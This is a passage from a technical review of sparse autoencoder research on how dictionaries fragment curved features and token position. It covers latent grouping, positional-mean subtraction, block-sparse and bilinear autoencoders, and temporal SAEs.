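| Single SAE latents | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| SAE latents grouped after training | 0.60–0.65 | 0.41–0.59 |
| Block-sparse featurizer | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Single latents inevitably score low because one direction can't reconstruct a circle. Grouping an ordinary SAE's latents after training closes more than half of the gap when features occur independently, so the group already contained much of the geometry. Grouping helps less when features tend to occur together.

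Jerpelea and Ananthram found that some manifolds still split when using blocks, almost always between two blocks that represented nearly perpendicular parts. This happened even with exactly one block available per feature. When they allowed eight active blocks for samples with four features, every feature split. Using blocks therefore helps, but allowing too many active blocks still causes redundancy, as it did for ordinary SAEs.

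The researchers don't fully understand why the splits form. They observed that two blocks often start learning the same feature at about the same time, then specialise in what the other misses. A selection rule that keeps strongly overlapping blocks from firing together raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 77% to 90%. Some of the fragmentation thus comes from training and is not an unavoidable result of sparse coding.

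The studies of dictionary size support a different kind of limit, related to the geometry of the activations. Zaher and colleagues found that Gemma Scope SAEs improve with width at different rates in different layers. Estimates of the activations' intrinsic dimension and curvature predicted these rates in held-out blocks of layers better than smooth functions of depth did. On the study's artificial data, curvature best predicted the remaining error, and SAEs reconstructed flat manifolds essentially perfectly.

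A flat combination of a few directions can closely match a curved surface only near one point, so some error is likely to remain between latents. Zaher and colleagues' results link curvature to reconstruction error. But they measured the geometry of each layer's activations with all concepts mixed together, so their results don't show how an SAE divides any particular concept.

### Does the framework apply to position?

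Position is always present, but this is consistent with the assumption that few manifolds are active at once, since one permanent manifold plus a few occasional ones is still a small number. The artificial data is more restrictive than the definition because it has no permanent manifold. Each sample contains four of the 48 manifolds, so each manifold is absent from 11 out of 12 samples.

How often a manifold is present affects the ideal code. Fel and colleagues derive their sparsity penalty from the probability π that a factor is present. The cost of switching on a block is

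λ = σ² log(V(1 − π)/π)

where σ² is the variance of the noise and V is the volume of the range of values the factor can take. They use the same π for every factor, but the derivation works equally well with a separate one for each. The ratio (1 − π)/π is 11 for a manifold that is present in one sample out of 12, and 0.01 for one that is present in 99%. As π approaches 1, the cost becomes negative without limit, so the ideal code never switches position off. An ordinary SAE still penalises latents for position on every token.

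The SAE's offset also works differently for a signal that is present on every token. If the offset moves to one side of a circle, both coordinates of every point can be non-negative, and two latents are enough to reconstruct the circle. If the circle were present on only some tokens, this offset would cause an error on the others. Position is always present, so an SAE could use the offset without that error, but its latents would then fire on nearly every token. Experiments with curves that are only sometimes present can't show whether the benefit of needing fewer latents outweighs the loss of sparsity.

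Two other candidate benchmarks do not fill this gap, because neither includes a signal that is always present and also varies. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) combines subspaces of up to 16 dimensions, and *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds a large constant vector to sparse data.

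| Artificial data | Active in each sample | Always present |
|---|---|---|
| Bhalla and colleagues | 4 of 48 manifolds | Nothing but slight noise |
| Jerpelea and Ananthram | 4 of 128 features, half of them curved | Nothing |
| *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* | 4 of 256 subspaces | Only noise |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | 8 of 100 directions | Nothing |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | About 34 of 16,384 directions | A constant vector |
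| *Activation Outliers and Feature Death* | 5 of 100 directions | A constant vector |
| Zaher and colleagues | One manifold | That manifold, with no other features |

A constant vector is a poor substitute for position because the SAE's offset can absorb it completely. Zaher and colleagues' manifolds are always present, like Michaud and colleagues' circles, but no other features compete with them for latents.

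The data from Gerasimov and colleagues is closer to continuous structure than the table suggests. Of their 100 directions, 20 lie in a single plane. Each sample uses eight random directions, so about 84% of samples include at least one of those 20. The SAEs recovered the plane in every run, but the individual directions within it reappeared only about 25% of the time. However, the samples contain sums of separate directions with fixed strength, not points that move along a curve.

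*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) offers only a theoretical analysis of variation that is always present. Its model adds random variation, spread evenly over many directions, to one stable direction in order to show that sparsity suppresses the variation. Variation of size b spread over 100 directions has a typical strength of only b/10 along each, which can fall below a latent's threshold. GPT-2's position signal is less vulnerable because it lies mostly in three directions at the input. The theoretical model also doesn't include a curve or any other features.

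To test whether constant presence changes how an SAE divides a curve, one could add a 49th manifold, such as a helix, to every sample in Bhalla and colleagues' data and compare it with the same helix at the usual frequency of one sample in 12. Repeating both conditions with a straight line would separate the effect of presence from the effect of curvature. The straight version would be easy to set up in *SynthSAEBench*, which lets users change how often each feature fires. Its most common feature currently fires with probability 0.4, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso leave manifolds to future work.

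## Can position be recovered from the fragments or removed beforehand?

An SAE that splits position into ranges often keeps enough of the curve to reconstruct it, provided we can tell which latents belong together. Two alternatives are to remove position from the activations before training the SAE, or to use a dictionary whose units can each represent a whole curve. Researchers have tested versions of all these ideas on other signals, but apparently not on token position.

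### Grouping latents by direction

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) describes a method for finding multi-dimensional features in trained SAEs. The method clusters latents with similar decoder directions, reconstructs activations from one cluster at a time, and projects the reconstructions onto pairs of principal components. Two scores rank the resulting point clouds. One tests whether a cloud is two independent features plotted against each other, and the other tests whether it is a mixture of features that rarely occur together. In GPT-2, the method found circles for weekdays, months and years.

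Clustering latents by cosine similarity could work well for position at GPT-2's input. If 24 latents are evenly spaced around a circle, neighbours are 15 degrees apart and have a cosine similarity of 0.97. Latents on opposite sides have a similarity of −1, so the clustering has to link latents through their neighbours instead of requiring every pair to be similar. Few token latents should join the group by mistake, because GPT-2's token and position embeddings are nearly perpendicular.

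Bhalla and colleagues group latents by when they fire rather than by direction, which they argue is generally an unreliable guide to which latents belong together. Two latents that span the plane of a circle may be perpendicular, and latents for distant parts of a curve may point in dissimilar directions.

### Grouping latents by when they fire

Their method uses the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. Let s_i be +1 if latent i fires on a token and −1 if it doesn't. The model gives each pattern of active and inactive latents the probability

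p(s) ∝ exp(Σ J_ij s_i s_j + Σ h_i s_i)

where the first sum runs over all pairs of latents. The field h_i accounts for how often latent i fires overall. The coupling J_ij describes the direct link between latents i and j once all the others are fixed, and it is zero if they are then independent. When latent j switches on, the odds that latent i fires change by a factor of exp(4J_ij). A coupling of +0.5 multiplies the odds by about 7.4, and a coupling of −1 divides them by about 55.

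The signs of the couplings indicate how the SAE represents a curve. Latents that capture the curve as a fixed group fire together, so their couplings are positive. In a shattered code, latents for different stretches of the curve exclude each other, so their couplings are negative. A diluted code has both positive and negative couplings. To find groups, Bhalla and colleagues run a community-detection algorithm on the absolute values of the couplings, so strong exclusion links latents as much as strong co-firing does. They then check that a few principal components dominate each group's codes.

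They compared this with four simpler measures, using three latents each for colours, weekdays and temperature in Llama 3.1 8B. Ising couplings and the probability that one latent fires given that another does gave the clearest groups. Decoder similarity and the correlation between activation strengths failed to recover them. (The fourth simpler measure was pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two latents fire together with what chance would predict.)

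The test covers only nine latents, and the way they were selected may have put decoder similarity at a disadvantage. The study's procedure for choosing latents picks the direction that explains the most variance, removes what it explains and repeats. If the nine latents came from this procedure, it would have favoured dissimilar directions within each group. The test also gives no reason to prefer the Ising model to the much simpler conditional probability.

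Using the Ising method without labels, researchers found separate groups for temperature, colours and political bias in an SAE with 32,768 latents. They also found a group they hadn't looked for, which tracks measurement error and imprecision in scientific texts. But they regard regrouping as a workaround, because latents that respond to several things make it less clear which latents fire together.

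### Would the Ising model find position?

The Ising model should be able to group position-range latents easily. In 128-token texts, a latent that fires on a range of 21 positions is active on about 16% of tokens. If two such latents with separate ranges were independent, they would fire together about 27,000 times in a million tokens, so a count of zero is clear evidence of exclusion. For 50 such latents, if neighbours have positive couplings and all other pairs have negative ones, 96% of the couplings are negative, which is the signature of shattering. A measure based only on co-firing would link neighbouring ranges but miss the exclusion between distant ones.

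At GPT-2's input, latents for different tokens also exclude each other, but their couplings with position latents should be close to zero because most tokens can occur at any position. The model should therefore separate position from tokens. It would do less well on the tokens themselves, because two latents that each fire once in 100,000 tokens would almost never coincide in a million tokens even if they were independent.

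A latent that fires on nearly every token is a harder case because its field explains almost all its behaviour, leaving only weak couplings. The model also leaves out activation strength, so a latent that rises steadily from 1 to 5 through the text looks the same at every position. Weak couplings aren't a problem for all the dense latents that Sun and colleagues studied. The two halves of an antipodal pair can each fire on more than a third of tokens and still have a strongly negative coupling. The model would find the pair, but reading the position would still require the strengths within each half.

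Bhalla and colleagues included sentence length among their test quantities but not token position, so these predictions are untested. An unsupervised method is also less necessary for position, because anyone running the model knows each token's position and can directly measure which latents depend on it.

### A direct check for mixed latents

A proposal on an online forum uses this fact. Its author worried that SAEs would mix position with meaning, and suggested calculating how much of each latent's variance position explains:

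share_i = Var_t(mean of f_i at position t) / Var(f_i)

A latent's score is the variance of its average activation across positions, divided by its total variance. If every latent scores close to 0% or 100%, the SAE has separated position from content.

For example, a latent that fires with equal strength on every token from position 40 to 60 scores 100%. If it fires on a random half of those tokens, its score drops to 46% in texts of 128 tokens. The latent for early positions that Dorrell found in layer 8 of GPT-2 would score only about 15%, assuming it fires on an average of 20% of tokens in its range, always with the same strength. A latent can therefore depend strongly on position and still score low, so it helps to plot the averages as well.

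The forum author thought that position would be harder to interpret than necessary even if it were cleanly separated, and recommended treating it as a special case. This was supposed to be easy in models that use rotary embeddings or add position embeddings only to queries and keys, but the causal mask and the first token can still bring positional information into the residual stream.

Another suggestion was to run the model twice with different position offsets and train the dictionary to predict the queries and keys of one run from those of the other. Only information unaffected by the shift would help with the prediction, so the dictionary would learn to leave out absolute position. In a purely rotary model this would achieve nothing, because a uniform shift changes neither the attention scores nor the signal from the mask.

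### Subtracting the positional mean

GPT-2's first layer, the subject of *Understanding positional features in layer 0 SAEs*, allows an exact correction because its input is a simple sum. For token w at position t,

x = E(w) + P(t), so x − P(t) = E(w)

Subtracting the position embedding leaves the token embedding E(w), which is the same wherever the token occurs. If the mix of tokens is the same at every position, subtracting the positional mean instead leaves E(w) plus the average row of the position table. The SAE's offset can account for this constant row. To run the rest of GPT-2 on the reconstructions, one would add the subtracted vector back.

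Removing position beforehand would reduce the possible inputs over 128 positions from about 6.4 million to 50,257. The roughly 50 position latents could then represent tokens instead. The SAE should also stop failing after position 128, because "bank" at position 700 would give the same input as "bank" at position 7.

In later layers, subtraction removes the average effect of position but not its interaction with content. The head in the earlier example, which gives the first token a share a of its attention, has the output a·v₀ + (1 − a)·v_c in text c, where v₀ is the first token's value vector and v_c is the average for the other tokens. If v̄ is the average of v_c over all texts, subtracting the positional mean leaves

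(1 − a)(v_c − v̄)

apart from a constant. This remainder averages to zero at every position, but its size still depends on a, which falls as the text goes on. If the first token has 50 times the weight of any other, 1 − a is 0.17 at position 10 and 0.67 at position 100. A latent for the text's subject would be four times as strong at the later position, even though the subject hasn't changed.

One could instead project out the whole subspace that the positional means span, which has about 11 or 12 dimensions in GPT-2. That would remove more of the interaction, but also any content encoded in those dimensions. The loss of content should be small in GPT-2, where position and context barely overlap, and larger in Llama 2.

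SAE developers often, but not always, subtract a single mean from the activations at all positions. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that Bricken and colleagues started the SAE's offset at the average activation, while later Anthropic releases omitted this step. OpenAI's researchers centred their data and said this helped training, but didn't test its effect separately. Subtracting a single mean shifts the whole positional curve without changing its shape. There seems to be no published test of subtracting a separate mean for each position.

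### What happens when a dominant component is removed

An experiment on a signal other than position gives some idea of what removal can achieve. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied extremely large values in a few dimensions on a few tokens. Because of these values, the first principal component accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the ten language models they tested.

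One latent could represent this component, but TopK SAEs typically spread it over 38 to 106 latents that differ from one training run to the next. Each of these latents points only partly along the component, and the parts that point in other directions cancel out across latents. Switching one off breaks the cancellation and damages the model's predictions, so the latent looks important. In the five worst-affected models, an average of 5% to 11% of the 50 latents that looked most important had a close match in another run.

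The remedy is to remove the component, train the SAE on what remains and add the component back to the output. If v is the component's direction and x is the centred activation, the reconstruction is

x̂ = SAE(x − (v · x)v) + (v · x)v

This method combines a sparse code with a rank-one part that has no sparsity penalty. In the affected models, the proportion of important latents with a match rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The error outside the component fell by 0.8–33.9%, depending on the model. Some of this gain came from the extra coefficient, but when Delisle and Tan reduced the sparse budget from 64 latents to 63 to compensate, four models kept 68–99.4% of the gain.

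Reserving a latent inside the SAE worked less well. Initializing one latent's direction along the component in GPT-2 reduced the typical number of latents sharing the component from 65 to one and raised matches among the important latents from 5.5% to 68%. But it also raised the error outside the component from 0.149 to 0.165 of the variance there.

The result supports removing a large, permanent signal before training, but position is harder to remove because it takes up several dimensions. Outside GPT-2, it may also be too weak for its removal to free much capacity. Removing the component didn't make the whole dictionary stable either. With or without it, between 44% and 68% of all latents had a match in another run.

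The two signals overlap at the start of the text. In Llama 3.1 8B, leaving out the first position reduces the component's share of the variance from 97% to 3%. If the first token's activation is the same in every text, as Ruscio and colleagues found in the related Llama 3.2 models, subtracting the positional mean would remove this outlier completely. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the component still accounts for 99.7% of the variance without the first position, so the same subtraction would leave most of the component.

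A dominant signal also distorts the usual measure of reconstruction quality. If a signal accounts for a share w of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it perfectly, the relative error on everything else is 1/(1 − w) times the reported error. If position made up half the variance, an SAE with a reported error of 1% would miss 2% of the remaining variance.

### Dictionaries with multi-dimensional units

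Block-sparse featurizers can represent a whole curve with a single block in a trained network as well as in artificial data. Fel and colleagues tested this on InceptionV1, an image classifier with neurons that detect curved lines at particular angles. Each neuron, like each latent of a TopK SAE, covers a narrow range of angles, while a single block responds to every angle and reconstructs the full circle.

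This block had 16 dimensions. Waves that complete one, two and three cycles per turn accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance in its output as the angle changed. Position signals in language models are also sums of slow waves, so a block should suit them too.

Blocks also take fewer bits to describe. Specifying which 12 of 24,576 latents are active takes about 146 bits. If the same latents form 8,192 blocks of three, specifying four active blocks takes about 47 bits. For DINOv3, another image model, Fel and colleagues found that blocks of two to four dimensions gave the shortest total descriptions. The position signal in GPT-2's later layers might need a larger block, and Jerpelea and Ananthram have proposed dictionaries with blocks of different sizes. They also extended blocks to crosscoders, the type of dictionary that divided Claude's character count into ranges.

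Bilinear autoencoders use curved units instead. A latent in an ordinary SAE depends on a weighted sum of the activation's entries. A bilinear latent depends on squares:

z = Σ λ_j (v_j · x)²

Here the v_j are directions and the λ_j are their weights. On a circle of radius 1, two perpendicular directions with weights of 1 give cos² θ + sin² θ = 1 at every angle. One latent therefore detects the whole circle, and projecting the activation onto its two directions gives the activation's location on the circle.

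In *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, Dooms and Gauderis (2025) identified such subspaces from the autoencoder's weights alone. One contained an off-centre circle for the first digits of years. In *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026) trained larger versions on the 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 language model. Latents that combined several squares had lower reconstruction error than single-square latents in every layer tested, and five dimensions were enough to describe most of them. But the individual latents weren't stable. They agreed by 15% to 50% between autoencoders that differed only in their sparsity penalty, while the subspaces agreed by more than 90% at similar levels of sparsity.

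A square is the same for x and −x, so if position runs along a line through the origin, the latent's value can't distinguish early from late positions, although the projection still shows the sign. The sparsity penalty may also discourage signals that are present on every token. It measures how evenly a latent's deviations from a learned offset are spread across tokens, from 0 when only one token deviates to 1 when the spread is perfectly even. Random, normally distributed deviations score about 0.8, however small they are, so a position latent that varies slightly on every token would receive a high penalty. No published work seems to test either bilinear autoencoders or block-sparse featurizers on token position.

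### Dictionaries that use the order of tokens

An ordinary SAE treats each activation separately, although position changes predictably from one token to the next. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) split each activation into a sparse part for new information and a part that an attention mechanism can predict from earlier activations. They report that up to 80% of an activation's variance lies in the space spanned by the preceding 500 activations.

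Most of the position signal should end up in the predictable part, because the same rotation and shift takes any position on a helix to the next. The sparse latents would then have little position signal left to divide into ranges. But the predictable part also contains slowly changing content, such as the events in a story, so it would not isolate position.

*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) keeps the usual SAE encoder and decoder but divides the latents into a high-level and a low-level group. The training loss encourages the high-level latents to stay similar between adjacent tokens and to differ between unrelated samples. This is meant to capture meaning, but position also meets both requirements, since adjacent tokens have almost the same position and two tokens drawn at random usually don't. The loss might therefore reward position-range latents in the high-level group.

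*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives each latent its own timescale and adds up its activations over the text. In Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, the slowest latents separated exam questions by subject more clearly than an ordinary SAE or a temporal SAE did. Position also changes slowly, so those latents may track it too, but this comparison can't show whether they do. Calculating how much of their variance position explains would be a simple test.
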